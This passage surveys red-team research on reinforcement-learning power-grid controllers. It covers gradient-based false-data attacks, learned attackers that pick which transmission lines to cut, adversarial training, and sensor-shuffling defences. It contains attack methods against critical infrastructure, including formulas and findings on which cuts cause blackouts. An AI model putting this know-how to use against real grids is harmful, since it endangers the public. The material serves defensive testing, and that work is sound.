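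Gradient methods look for the direction in which the controller is most sensitive. Let *s* be the true readings and *J* a measure of how far the controller's choice has moved in the attacker's favour. The gradient of *J* gives, for each reading, how much *J* would rise if that reading went up slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every reading by the full budget *δ*, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient:

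*s*_adv = *s* + *δ* × sign(∇*J*(*s*))

This takes one calculation, but it assumes that the direction that works for a tiny change still works for a large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It takes a small step of size *α*, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

*s*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π[*s*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *α* × sign(∇*J*(*s*⁽ᵏ⁾))]

The symbol Π means that any reading that has strayed outside the budget goes back to its edge.

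Both formulas need the controller's internal parameters. In a black-box test, the attacker can estimate the gradient by asking the controller what it would do with slightly different readings:

*gᵢ* ≈ [*L*(*s* + *h eᵢ*) − *L*(*s* − *h eᵢ*)] / 2*h*

Here *L* is the score under attack, *h* is a small number and *eᵢ* selects reading *i* alone. Suppose the controller gives its preferred action a score of 5.00. The score falls to 4.97 when one line's reading is slightly higher and rises to 5.03 when it is slightly lower. An attacker who wants to make the action less attractive will therefore raise that reading. The estimate takes two queries per reading, so a grid with 200 readings needs 400 queries for each update. The estimate can be fairly crude because the attack uses only its sign.

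A gradient method searches for the change in measurements that most distorts the controller's next decision, regardless of whether a mistake at that hour would do any harm. A learned attacker can take timing into account. It is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning on many simulated runs. Its reward rises as the controller's long-term reward falls, so it can learn to wait until a mistake would do more harm.

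An attacker trained against a simulator may find faults in the simulator. In *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one learned attacker exploited a numerical instability in the simulated grid. The attacks found in the study were also simple enough to detect easily in practice, and the training runs seemed sensitive to their random starting values. Even so, the attackers consistently singled out the same subset of buses, which could help a defender decide what to protect first. A tester should replay any surprising attack in a second simulator, or at least with a shorter time step, before reporting it as a weakness of the controller.

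### Early tests with small changes

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Yize Chen and three colleagues attacked several learned controllers using estimated gradients and a budget of 5%. The attacker could query the controllers but not read their parameters. Two controllers, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C respectively, adjusted generators and storage on a 39-bus grid to keep voltages and flows within limits. For comparison, a conventional optimiser did the same job using a simplified model of the grid. The table gives the average reward over 200 test samples, with values closer to zero being better.

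| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The attack hurt the learned controllers much more than the optimiser. Random noise of the same overall size did far less damage, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. In a separate example on a 6-bus grid, false readings led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand, and one line was overloaded for more than eight hours of a simulated day.

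These results are imprecise, however. The PPO controller did better with random noise than without it, which surely reflects chance or poor training. Its reward under attack had a standard deviation of 12.5, almost as large as the average.

The same experiment on topology control is weaker evidence because the controller barely worked even without an attack, surviving an average of about 18 steps, or an hour and a half. The gradient attack cut that to 5 steps and reduced the average reward from 202 to 42. This shows that bad data can make a poor controller worse, but a good one had still not been tested.

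### Three attackers against one topology controller

Tjhay and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. They tested a pre-trained baseline controller called the curriculum agent and averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps each, which is a small sample for rare failures.

The controller faced the random faults described above, at five different rates, and two deliberate attackers whose small changes were limited to 10%. One attacker used estimated gradients and PGD at every step to lower the score of the controller's preferred action. The other, a learned attacker, could do nothing, use FGSM to push the controller towards a particular action, or ignore the limit and replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. None of these faults or attackers acted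 on the grid itself, unlike attackers that disconnect lines.

Tjhay and colleagues divide their metrics into robustness, meaning how well the controller keeps up its performance, and resilience, meaning how well it recovers.

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| Robustness: reward drop | Total reward without the attack minus total reward with it |
| Robustness: survival | Number of steps before the grid fails |
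| Robustness: reward per action | Total reward divided by the number of steps in which the controller did something |
| Robustness: changed actions | Number of steps in which false readings changed the controller's choice |
| Robustness: similarity | How much the changed action has in common with the original, with 1 for identical actions and 0 for nothing in common |
| Robustness: weak spots | For each reading, how often altering it coincided with a changed action |
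| Resilience: area | Area between the reward curves with and without the attack |
| Resilience: degradation and recovery time | Time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and from there to the highest reward that follows |
| Resilience: lowest and highest reward | Depth of the fall and extent of the recovery |
| Resilience: grid similarity | How close the true grid state is to its state in the unattacked run |

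The similarity score averages two parts, one for shared changes and one for shared substations. Suppose the original action connects the end of a line to busbar 1, and the changed action connects it to busbar 2. Both actions affect the same substation, so the substation part is 1. The changes are almost the same, so the change part is 0.5, and the similarity score is 0.75. A score near zero means the changed action is unrelated to the original.

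The main results, with the first three rows as a percentage of performance without an attack, were:

| Result | Random faults, 20% of steps | Random faults, every step | Gradient attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Above 90% | Fell below 90% on reward, survival or both | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Survival | About 95% | As above | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Reward per action | Much lower than normal | Much lower than normal | Above 120% | Below 30% |
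| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed actions | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |

The controller coped well with random faults, although it needed more switching actions to earn the same reward. A test that recorded only blackouts would have missed the increase.

Tjhay and colleagues take the gradient result as a sign that the controller withstands such attacks, but it could equally mean that the attack was weak. The program altered readings at every step and changed fewer than two decisions in a thousand. When it did change a decision, the new action was often similar to the original, because the attack was designed only to make the best action less attractive, regardless of what replaced it. The rise in reward per action suggests that some of the actions it prevented were unnecessary.

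Under the learned attacker, runs lasted less than 30% as long as usual. The attacker changed about 1.6 times as many decisions as the most frequent random faults did, but it did far more damage than that ratio would suggest. Its choice of when and what to attack probably explains much of the difference.

But the learned attacker could exceed the 10% limit and the gradient attack could not, so the 30% figure reflects both the learned attacker's search method and its larger budget, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Random faults are a somewhat fairer comparison because they could also zero a reading, but they could not be combined deliberately. To measure how much the learning contributed, the testers would have to run the learned attacker with only the changes allowed under the 10% limit, and give a random attacker all the learned attacker's options.

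It is also doubtful that such an attacker would go unnoticed. Tjhay and colleagues intended both deliberate attacks to escape the notice of human experts. But a sudden zero reading on one line, with normal flows on its neighbours, would leave a large residual in most state estimators, and a very large reading should fail even a basic range check. The test altered the controller's input directly, so neither check was applied. An operator with the same controller could learn a lot by repeating the test with those checks in place.

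The resilience figures are harder to interpret. As random faults became more frequent, the area between the reward curves per 1,000 steps went from 47 to 146, 55, 111 and then 78. More faults should do more damage, so a measure that varies this way is probably too unstable to rank controllers. The learned attacker was by far the most destructive, yet it scored 109, lower than two of the five random fault levels. It also caused the fewest separate drops in reward, at 0.38 per 1,000 steps. A run that ends early in a blackout leaves less time to record further drops and recoveries, so these figures mean little without the survival time.

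Recovery time is defined in a flawed way. It runs to the highest reward after the low point, even if that reward is below the original level, so a controller that never fully recovers still gets a recovery time. The grid's similarity to its unattacked state is more informative. After the learned attacker's disturbances, the grid took an average of 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to come closest to that state, compared with 452 steps for the gradient attack and between 288 and 339 for random faults. In one episode, the controller recovered from a large deviation in about 20 steps but needed 200 for a smaller one shortly afterwards, so the size of a disturbance did not predict how long its effects would last.

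The weak-spot metric has the most direct practical use, because an operator could use it to decide which sensors to duplicate or protect. On this test grid, it identified several line flows and the demand at one substation as the readings most likely to change the controller's decision under the gradient attack. Tjhay and colleagues have not set pass marks for any of their metrics. They leave it to future work to agree these with the people who would rely on the controller.

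### Does hardening against one attack help against another?

Once a test has found harmful readings, researchers can train the controller on them, a method called adversarial training. Chung and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, using a simulated distribution network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Their controller sets inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour. Its reward falls when voltages deviate from nominal, equipment operates too often or the network loses energy.

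Chung and Zhang trained three versions for 9,000 simulated days each. One saw only true readings. The other two saw true readings for the first 1,000 days to learn the basics, then received false voltage readings with a probability of 50%, generated by FGSM for one version and PGD for the other. The attacks were white-box and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal voltage, twice the permitted deviation of 5%. Chung and Zhang used 10 demand profiles for training, two for evaluation during development and three for the final test, with random scaling between 80% and 120%. The final test covered 50 days, or 1,200 hourly decisions.

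The unhardened controller did badly:

| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Share of readings changed by the maximum | – | 92.1% | 43.9% |

FGSM reduced the reward more, but PGD pushed many more voltages outside the permitted band. Which attack is worse depends on the definition of harm, and an operator would presumably care more about the voltages. PGD changed fewer than half of the readings by the full amount allowed, so the size of an attack's changes is not a reliable measure of its harm.

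Chung and Zhang then tested each hardened controller against both attacks:

| Training attack | Test attack | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Voltage violations | Switching operations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | PGD | −6.88 | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| PGD | FGSM | −6.73 | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
| PGD | PGD | −6.73 | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

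Training against one attack also protected the controller fairly well against the other. Training against PGD eliminated violations under both attacks. Training against FGSM left 257 violations under PGD, about 5% as many as the unhardened controller had. The PGD-trained controller needed about 40% more switching to avoid violations under FGSM than under PGD.

This is good evidence that a controller should train against the stronger of two related attacks, but much weaker evidence of general robustness. FGSM and PGD use the same gradient, budget and voltage readings, and differ mainly in how many steps they take. Chung and Zhang did not test a learned attacker, missing data, a larger budget or false readings chosen to pass a residual test. Of these tests, an operator would most want to see the learned attacker, given the results of Tjhay and colleagues.

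Both hardened controllers beat the unhardened one even when nobody attacked, and the unhardened one caused 650 violations on true data. Chung and Zhang suggest that false readings exposed the hardened controllers to a wider range of conditions during training. If so, part of the improvement may have little to do with attacks, and random noise of the same size might have produced some of it with much less computation. Training a fourth controller on such noise would have shown whether it could.

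### When the attacker adapts to the defence

An operator can try to stop false readings from reaching their targets instead of hardening the controller. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that keeps changing the identity labels on the sensors' data streams. The control centre can restore the correct labels by using a secret key shared with the point where the data is combined, or by predicting what each sensor should report. An attacker who has learned which stream belongs to which sensor will often alter the wrong one, and the inconsistent result should fail the residual test. Every few seconds, a policy trained by reinforcement learning selects how many streams to shuffle and which ones. The defence protects state estimation in general, not a particular AI controller.

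Their main metric is the share of stealthy attacks. It multiplies attack accuracy, the share of false readings that still reach the intended sensors, by the share of affected sensors that the residual test misses:

stealthy share = attack accuracy × (1 − detection rate)

On the 14-bus grid, 31.55% of false readings reached their targets, and the test detected 93.15% of the affected sensors. Multiplying 31.55% by the 6.85% of affected sensors that the test missed gives 2.16%. A separate metric, estimation deviation, measures the error in the recovered readings at the intended targets, relative to their true values.

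Haider and colleagues first used a fixed set of attacks that could pass the residual test on an undefended grid. They then trained an adaptive attacker by reinforcement learning. It could see how much the defender was shuffling, though not which streams. The defender trained against this attacker, and the attacker then trained again against the improved defender, so the attacker had the last move. These are the results for the main version of the defence:

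| Test grid | Stealthy share, fixed attacks | Stealthy share, adaptive attacker | Estimation deviation, fixed attacks | Estimation deviation, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.16% | 2.57% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 2.91% | 1.78% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 1.70% | 1.14% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The defence held up against the adaptive attacker when measured by the stealthy share, and even seemed to improve on two of the three grids, but it got much worse on all three when measured by the error in the readings. Haider and colleagues put the increase in error at up to 2.6 times. That is correct for the 14-bus grid, but their figures for the 118-bus grid give an increase of about four times. The exact multiple is uncertain because results on that grid varied widely between runs.

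The attacker's reward explains the split, because it weighted estimation deviation most heavily and penalised detection less, and nothing required the false readings to be consistent with one another. The attacker learned to do damage even if the residual test caught most of it. A defence judged only by its detection rate can therefore look strong while the readings passed to a controller become less accurate.

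It is hard to say how much of the extra error comes from the attacker's adaptation, because the defender also changed between the two tests. Haider and colleagues give no result for the adaptive attacker against an undefended grid, which would have shown how much the shuffling still helped.

One test gave the attacker the secret key and used a version of the defence that relies on the key alone. With no shuffling, 30.6% of attacks on the 14-bus grid were stealthy. With a fifth of the sensors shuffled and the key compromised, the share rose to 46.2%, because restoring the wrong order sometimes put the false readings back where the attacker wanted them. At full shuffling, the share fell to 5.5%, but estimation deviation reached 100%. A red team testing a controller with such a defence should include a stolen key among its cases.

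Detection was also lower in a hardware-in-the-loop trial, where one real sensor and 18 virtual ones sent live data. The detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session, compared with about 93% in simulation. The trial used a coordinated attack on several sensors at once. The defence has so far been tested against the adaptive attacker only in simulation.

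## Lost lines: tests that change the grid under a dispatch controller

Line-loss tests check whether a controller with accurate measurements can keep the grid running after an attacker takes a transmission line out of service, as a storm or a saboteur might. The controller sees the loss at the next step and has to relieve any overload on neighbouring lines before protection equipment disconnects them too. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 challenge in which a line may stay above its limit for three five-minute steps and trips on the fourth. A line trips immediately if its load is more than twice the limit.

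### The competition and its opponent

Most of these tests grew out of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants submit a controller, and the organisers run it in the Grid2Op simulator using demand and generation data that is new to the controller. According to Zetto and colleagues, the first edition used a 14-substation grid and allowed only switching actions.

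In 2020, the organisers held one competition without an attacker and another, the robustness track, in which a program called the opponent disconnected lines. Entrants could read in advance on CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* page that the opponent would attack lines every day at different times, in 24 hidden test scenarios of one week each.

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), three RTE researchers, explain the design in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. The opponent can attack 10 lines. All of them also go out of service for planned maintenance, so the controllers had met their absence before. Once in every 24 hours, at a random moment, the opponent disconnects one line for four hours, and the controller cannot reconnect it during that time. The probability of choosing line *i* is proportional to:

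*ρᵢ* / *αᵢ*

Here *ρᵢ* is the line's present loading and *αᵢ* is its average loading. Suppose there were only two lines. One usually runs at 80% of its limit and is at 80% now, and the other usually runs at 40% and is at 60% now. The ratios are 1 and 1.5, so the opponent cuts the second line with a probability of 60%, although it is less heavily loaded. The formula is a compromise, because Omnes and colleagues wanted damaging attacks but also wanted to spread them across all 10 lines so that entrants could not easily predict them.

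They ran four leading entries and two simple baselines with and without the opponent. A controller that does nothing scores 0, completing the scenario scores 80, and an immediate blackout scores −100.

| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness-track entry A | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Robustness-track entry B | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Robustness-track entry C | 73.7 | 45.0 |
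| Entry from the competition without an opponent | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |
| Baseline that does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Entry C scored best on a quiet grid and third under attack. The entry from the other competition lost two-thirds of its score. This looks like a benefit of training with the opponent, but Omnes and colleagues had only one strong entry of that kind and draw no firm conclusion.

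Many later papers report how many steps a controller survived, a crude measure that captures the time until the first serious failure but not its size. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) explains that Grid2Op ends a run as soon as any customer demand goes unmet. A run can also end because the power-flow calculation finds no solution. A power cut in one village therefore counts the same as a national blackout.

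### The attacker's decision problem

The competition's opponent chooses lines at random, with some preference for busy ones. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent but did not try it, because they would have needed several reliable and different controllers to train it against. The competitions soon produced such controllers, and in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to beat the winning entries. The attacker's decision problem had the same form as the controller's.

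| | Controller | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Connections, generation, demand and line flows | The same |
| Can do | Switch lines, regroup busbars, redispatch generators | Disconnect one line from a fixed list, or wait |
| Frequency | Every step | One attack every *k* steps, with *k* = 50 |
| Reward | *r* | −*r* |

The controller's reward at each step is:

*r* = *C* − (energy lost in the lines + cost of redispatch) while the grid runs, and 0 after a blackout

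The constant *C* is large enough to keep the reward positive during normal operation. The attacker therefore loses reward with every step the grid survives, so its best result is an early blackout.

At each step, the attacker looks at the grid and may cut a line. The simulator recalculates the flows, the controller responds to the damaged grid, and the simulator moves on. The controller's parameters *θ* stay fixed while the attacker trains, so from the attacker's side the controller is simply part of the grid. Training adjusts the attacker's own parameters *θ′* to solve:

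minimise *J*(*θ*, *θ′*) over *θ′*

*J* is the total reward the controller can expect. Timing matters because the attacker can strike only so often. Suppose that cutting a line now would not cause a blackout, but cutting it at the evening peak, 20 steps later, would. An attacker that strikes now has to wait 50 steps to strike again, so it does better to wait 20 steps for the peak, a choice that a random opponent never makes.

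Omnes and colleagues had already pointed out that tests should aim for the strongest attacker, because a controller that withstands the best possible attacker within a given budget also withstands every weaker one. Success against a weak attacker doesn't guarantee that the controller will withstand a stronger one.

### What the learned attacker achieved

Pan and colleagues attacked the KAIST controller, which won the 2020 competition that had no opponent, and the PARL controller, which won the robustness track. The larger grid has 36 substations and 59 lines and is part of a standard 118-bus test case. A full run lasts 864 steps, or three days. The table gives the average number of steps each controller survived in 10 test scenarios. The weighted random attacker is more likely to attack lines that carry more power.

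| Attacker | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted random | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The two controllers ran on different versions of the larger grid, so the PARL controller's 7 steps are not evidence that it is weaker than the KAIST controller.

Seven steps is 35 minutes. Pan and colleagues report that the learned attacker usually needed only one cut to cause a blackout. Both averages are consistent with this because they are below the 50-step wait between attacks, so the limit on attack frequency hardly restrained this attacker.

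Pan and colleagues also claim that their attack is much stronger than the random ones. That is clearly true for the PARL controller and for the small grid, but the result for the KAIST controller on the larger grid is less convincing. Random cuts alone reduced that controller's survival from 738 steps to 55, and the learned attacker reduced it by another 20. When they ran the same controller again for their defence experiment, it survived 44 steps under the weighted random attacker and 46 under the learned one, so the learned attack was no stronger. The controller had won a competition with no unplanned line losses, so it probably never learned to handle them, and almost any attacker could make it fail.

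The PARL result is better evidence of the value of a learned attacker. This controller had won a contest designed to test robustness, against an opponent that favoured heavily loaded lines. It lasted somewhat longer under the weighted random attacker than under the purely random one, perhaps because it had trained against a similar opponent. The learned attacker, which selected its line deliberately, ended the run almost at once. An operator who relied on the competition result would have badly overestimated the controller's robustness.

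### Why keeping the controller secret does not help much

Pan and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker trains against the very controller it will attack, and black-box if it trains against a stand-in. To see how well attacks transfer, they trained attackers against three controllers and tried each attacker on all three. The NANYANG controller came third in the competition that KAIST won, and D3QN is a weak baseline supplied with the simulator's software. These are steps survived, taking the worst of three attempts for each attacker:

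| Attacker trained against | Attacking KAIST | Attacking NANYANG | Attacking D3QN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| KAIST | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| NANYANG | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| D3QN | 444 | 409 | 25 |

An attacker trained only against the KAIST controller reduced the NANYANG controller's survival from 451 steps to 98, while the attacker trained against the NANYANG controller itself reduced it to 186. The choice of training opponent mattered more here than white-box access, which is supposed to give an upper bound on the attacker's strength. The attacker trained against D3QN did far less harm to the two better controllers. D3QN fails early whatever happens, so the attacker probably learned little from it about which line cuts matter.

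Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding the controller's code or training method is not a sufficient defence. The table supports this conclusion, but every attacker in the experiment could practise on an accurate simulator of the target grid, including its demand and generation. An outsider without that simulator would find the attack harder, so network data probably deserves more protection than the model file.

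Pan and colleagues believe the attack transferred because the attacker had learned which lines are critical, not weaknesses specific to one controller. If so, part of the finding is about the grid. A line whose loss defeats three different controllers may be one that no controller can operate the grid without, and an ordinary outage study might have found it.

The same table gives a reason not to choose a controller by its benchmark score. Without an attack, KAIST survived much longer than NANYANG, but it failed sooner under two of the three attackers. Pan and colleagues suggest that NANYANG may be sturdier because it combines two policies and picks the more promising action, though they did not test this.

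### Training on weak attacks and strong ones

The learned attacker also provides hard cases for training. Pan and colleagues first trained the KAIST controller for 100 rounds without attacks, then for another 100 with a fixed attacker cutting lines. They trained one version against each type of attacker and tested every version against all the types. A full run is again 864 steps.

| Trained against | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Learned |
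|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training the controller on the learned attacker raised its survival under that attacker from 46 steps to 333. After training on random attacks, survival under the same attacker was 24 steps. The drop from 46 to 24 may be chance, since the standard errors are 10 and 8 steps, but there is no sign that this training helped.

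This result can mislead anyone who hardens a controller and then repeats the test that exposed the problem. The version trained on random cuts survived 102 steps under random cuts instead of 65, and 141 under weighted random cuts instead of 44. A team with only those two attackers would have reported a successful fix. The training probably fell short because most random cuts are easy to handle, so the controller rarely met the cases that would defeat it. In an example from the small grid, the learned attacker's cut overloaded three lines, whereas a random cut typically overloaded none. Testers should keep at least one attacker that the developers have not trained against, and it should be stronger than the ones the developers have.

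The 333 steps also call for caution because Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed while the controller trained, and did not train a new attacker against the hardened controller. An attacker that adapts would probably find other weak points, much as the adaptive attacker did against the shuffled sensor streams. They left alternating training of the two for later work, citing evidence from other fields that it converges slowly and may not add robustness. The hardened controller also did well against random and weighted random cuts, which it had not trained on, and this is better evidence of general improvement.

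It also improved without an attack, completing all 10 scenarios, while every other version had at least one blackout. The versions trained on the weaker attacks gained little, so if they had the same additional rounds, extra training time is unlikely to explain the improvement. But surviving 333 steps still means a blackout after about 28 hours. Its average score under the learned attacker was −39, worse than the score for doing nothing on an unattacked grid. Adversarial training made the controller considerably less fragile, but an operator could not have used either version.

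### How much of the loss a better controller could have avoided

The PARL controller's fall from 864 steps to 7 may be partly due to the grid rather than the controller. Excess loss, the gap between the controller's result and the best achievable one under the same attack, measures the controller's share. Pan and colleagues did not calculate it, but their defence table gives a minimum for the KAIST controller. Under the learned attacker, the original version lost 818 of the 864 steps. The hardened version survived 287 steps longer against the same attacker on the same grid, so a better controller could have avoided at least 35% of that loss. Nobody knows how much of the other 531 steps was avoidable. The PARL controller has no hardened version to compare with, so its 7 steps could mean a bad controller, an attack that no controller could have withstood, or some of each.

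The choice of lines affects the result. Pan and colleagues limited the attacker to about 10 of the 59 lines and excluded any whose loss blacked out the grid immediately. This makes the test fairer to the controller, because no single cut ends the run before it can respond. In their illustrated example, the unhardened controller left one line overloaded a step after the cut, and the grid lost stability five steps later and blacked out soon afterwards. The hardened controller redistributed the power after the same cut and kept the grid running, so that blackout was avoidable. But other cuts may start a collapse that no action can stop, and the test would still count them against the controller.

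A tester could settle this case by case by saving the simulated grid's state just before each successful attack and giving it to an optimiser, along with which line is about to be lost. If the optimiser finds no way to keep the grid running, the finding should go to the people who plan the network. Running the same attacks against a controller that does nothing would also reveal cases where the tested controller's actions made matters worse.

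The attacker may not have needed to learn anything. One cut was usually enough, and there were only about 10 lines to choose from. Trying every line at every five-minute step of a day takes about 2,900 short simulations and gives a complete list of the dangerous single cuts, instead of just the ones a training run happened to find. Learned attackers become worthwhile when several cuts have to work together, or when the grid has too many lines to try them all.

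Pan and colleagues argue that their grids approach the size of real ones and that the results should carry over. The size claim is hard to accept, because a national transmission grid has thousands of nodes and theirs has 36 substations, so each line in theirs matters far more. The bigger difference is that real operators have to obey the N-1 rule, while these controllers only had to keep costs down and avoid blackouts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such training can leave a grid one line away from collapse, but much weaker evidence that losing a single line would collapse a grid whose operators enforce the rule.

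### Preparing for a loss and repairing it afterwards

Omnes and colleagues had looked at exactly this in 2020. They ran the leading controllers without the opponent and, at every step, simulated the loss of each of the 10 lines in turn. A line scored 1 if its loss overloaded nothing and 0 otherwise. They sorted the lines from worst to best and added up the scores *S* with falling weights:

*R* = Σ *wⱼ* *Sⱼ*, with *wⱼ* = exp(−*λ*(*j* − 1)/(*n* − 1))

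Here *n* is the number of lines, and *λ* sets how steeply the weights fall. They chose it so that the worst 20% of lines carry 95% of the total weight. For 10 lines, the measure then compares with two simpler ones as follows, as a share of the maximum:

| Losses that would cause an overload | Equal weights | Omnes and colleagues | Worst line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
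| 1 of 10 | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 70% | 1% | 0% |

If all lines are weighted equally, a grid with one fatal weakness scores as nearly safe. Counting only the worst line gives the same score for one weakness as for 10. The weighted sum penalizes a fatal weakness heavily but can still give two bad controllers different scores.

Entry A came first on almost all 24 scenarios. The other two robustness-track entries did little better than the baseline that only reconnects lines, although they had easily beaten it in tests with the opponent. Omnes and colleagues think these controllers rely on repairing the grid after a loss. Repairs don't count in the researchers' measure, which is taken before the controller can respond.

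A controller that repairs well can score highly against an opponent while routinely running the grid in breach of the N-1 rule. If a repair fails or the dispatcher hesitates, the grid has no safety margin. A line-loss test should therefore report both how often the grid was unprepared for a lost line and how often the controller recovered.

### Current controllers under an opponent

Studies since 2024 have tested newer controllers against lost lines, mostly with opponents that follow fixed or random rules. These opponents differ widely in which lines they can cut and how often. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the opponent can cut any line and acts at every step, to imitate a spreading natural disaster. The 2020 competition allowed one cut a day, from a list of 10 lines. Survival figures from different papers are comparable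 only if the papers set the same limits on attacks.

Some of this work supports the benefit of training against an opponent. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained controllers on a five-substation grid with and without an opponent. They measured how many training steps a controller needed before it could complete an unattacked scenario and never fail it again. One design needed about 780,000 steps without the opponent and about 120,000 with it, and the scenarios included two held back from training. The grid is tiny, but the result agrees with the gain Pan and colleagues saw on quiet days and with Chung and Zhang's findings for voltage control.

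A test without an opponent can also leave whole parts of a controller untested. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) examined simple rules for reconnecting and disconnecting lines. On a grid without attacks, the rules almost never applied and had a negligible effect. With an opponent, the controllers reconnected lines three or four times per episode. Zetto and colleagues report near-perfect survival but describe no opponent in their tests, so their result provides little evidence about recovery from a lost line.

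Dogoulis and Cordy included an opponent in the hardest of their three tests, a 118-bus grid divided into three areas. The opponent could cut up to one line in each area at once. Their controller survived 435 of 2,017 steps on average, compared with 113 for a standard reinforcement learning controller and 718 for a switching-only version of LJN, an adaptation of the winning 2023 entry. On the 36-substation grid without an opponent, their controller had lasted 1,774 steps. The drop can't be attributed to the opponent alone, because the grid and the available actions also changed. Each average also covers only five test weeks. Running the 118-bus test without the opponent would have shown how much of the drop the attacks caused.

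The best recent result comes from a controller with no learned policy, which Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the 2026 challenge named after the European project AI4REALNET. The challenge used a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. The controller generates possible actions with optimisation and flow calculations, simulates them 10 minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 final test weeks. The team tried adding learned components to propose and rank actions, but found no detectable benefit.

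The opponent in this challenge could attack 22 lines in three regions, with an average of 32 hours between scheduled attacks in each region. The most heavily loaded line in a region was four times as likely to be the target as the least loaded. But the rules contained a loophole: if any attackable line in a region was already out of service, the opponent cancelled its attack there. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had their controller keep one chosen line open in each region whenever loading allowed. Over 764 local test runs, this had the following effect:

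| Version of the controller | Attacks carried out | Weeks completed, of 764 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the chosen lines | 62 | 706 |
| Does not open them | 2,378 | 679 |

Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and state that the attack counts measure exposure, not resistance to attack. The second row is more reassuring, because the opponent attacked 38 times as often and the controller still completed 89% of the weeks. But that version also left a region's only disconnected attackable line open as long as nothing on the grid was overloaded. This cancelled some attacks, so its completion rate is still somewhat flattering.

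The loophole also penalised the sensible step of reconnecting lines. A baseline that did only this completed 92 weeks, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, because each reconnection exposed a region to attack again. In the 2020 competition, the same strategy had clearly beaten doing nothing. A red team that reports only scheduled attacks would miss this effect, so it should log how many attacks the opponent carried out. It should also let the attacker choose another line when its first choice is unavailable. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that such an attacker could exploit the grid's loss of spare capacity when the controller keeps lines open.

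No later study seems to have tried Pan and colleagues' learned line attack on a controller from 2025 or 2026. The learned attacker that Tjhay and colleagues used in 2025 changed measurements but did not disconnect lines. We therefore don't know how current controllers would perform against an attacker that chooses which lines to disconnect and when. We can't infer this from results on 2020-era controllers, because newer ones simulate more of their actions before taking them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues call for attackers that adapt their timing and targets, and their own controller, with its cancellation rule removed, would be a good first one to test.

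## Compromised inverters and batteries: an independent red team against a voltage controller

A control room sees at once when an attacker disconnects a transmission line, but an attacker on a local distribution network could change the settings of many small devices, each by too little to look suspicious. SPADES, a US research project that ended in July 2023, tested a learned controller against attacks of this kind. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) designed the controller, and a group at the engineering company Siemens acted as the red team. Berkeley Lab's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)* (2023) describes the results.

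When an attacker takes over some of a network's batteries and solar panels, the SPADES controller adjusts the others to offset the harm. The red team had to find out when this defence stops working.

### Why small changes add up

The inverters of solar panels and batteries can measure the local voltage and adjust their output to correct it. Inverters on the same street share wires, so each one's correction changes the voltage that the others measure. With suitable settings, their combined corrections keep the voltage steady. If many inverters react a little too strongly, the voltage overshoots, they all correct the overshoot, and it swings back. Other changes to the settings can push the voltage up in one place and down in another. Both effects can damage sensitive equipment or cause it to disconnect.

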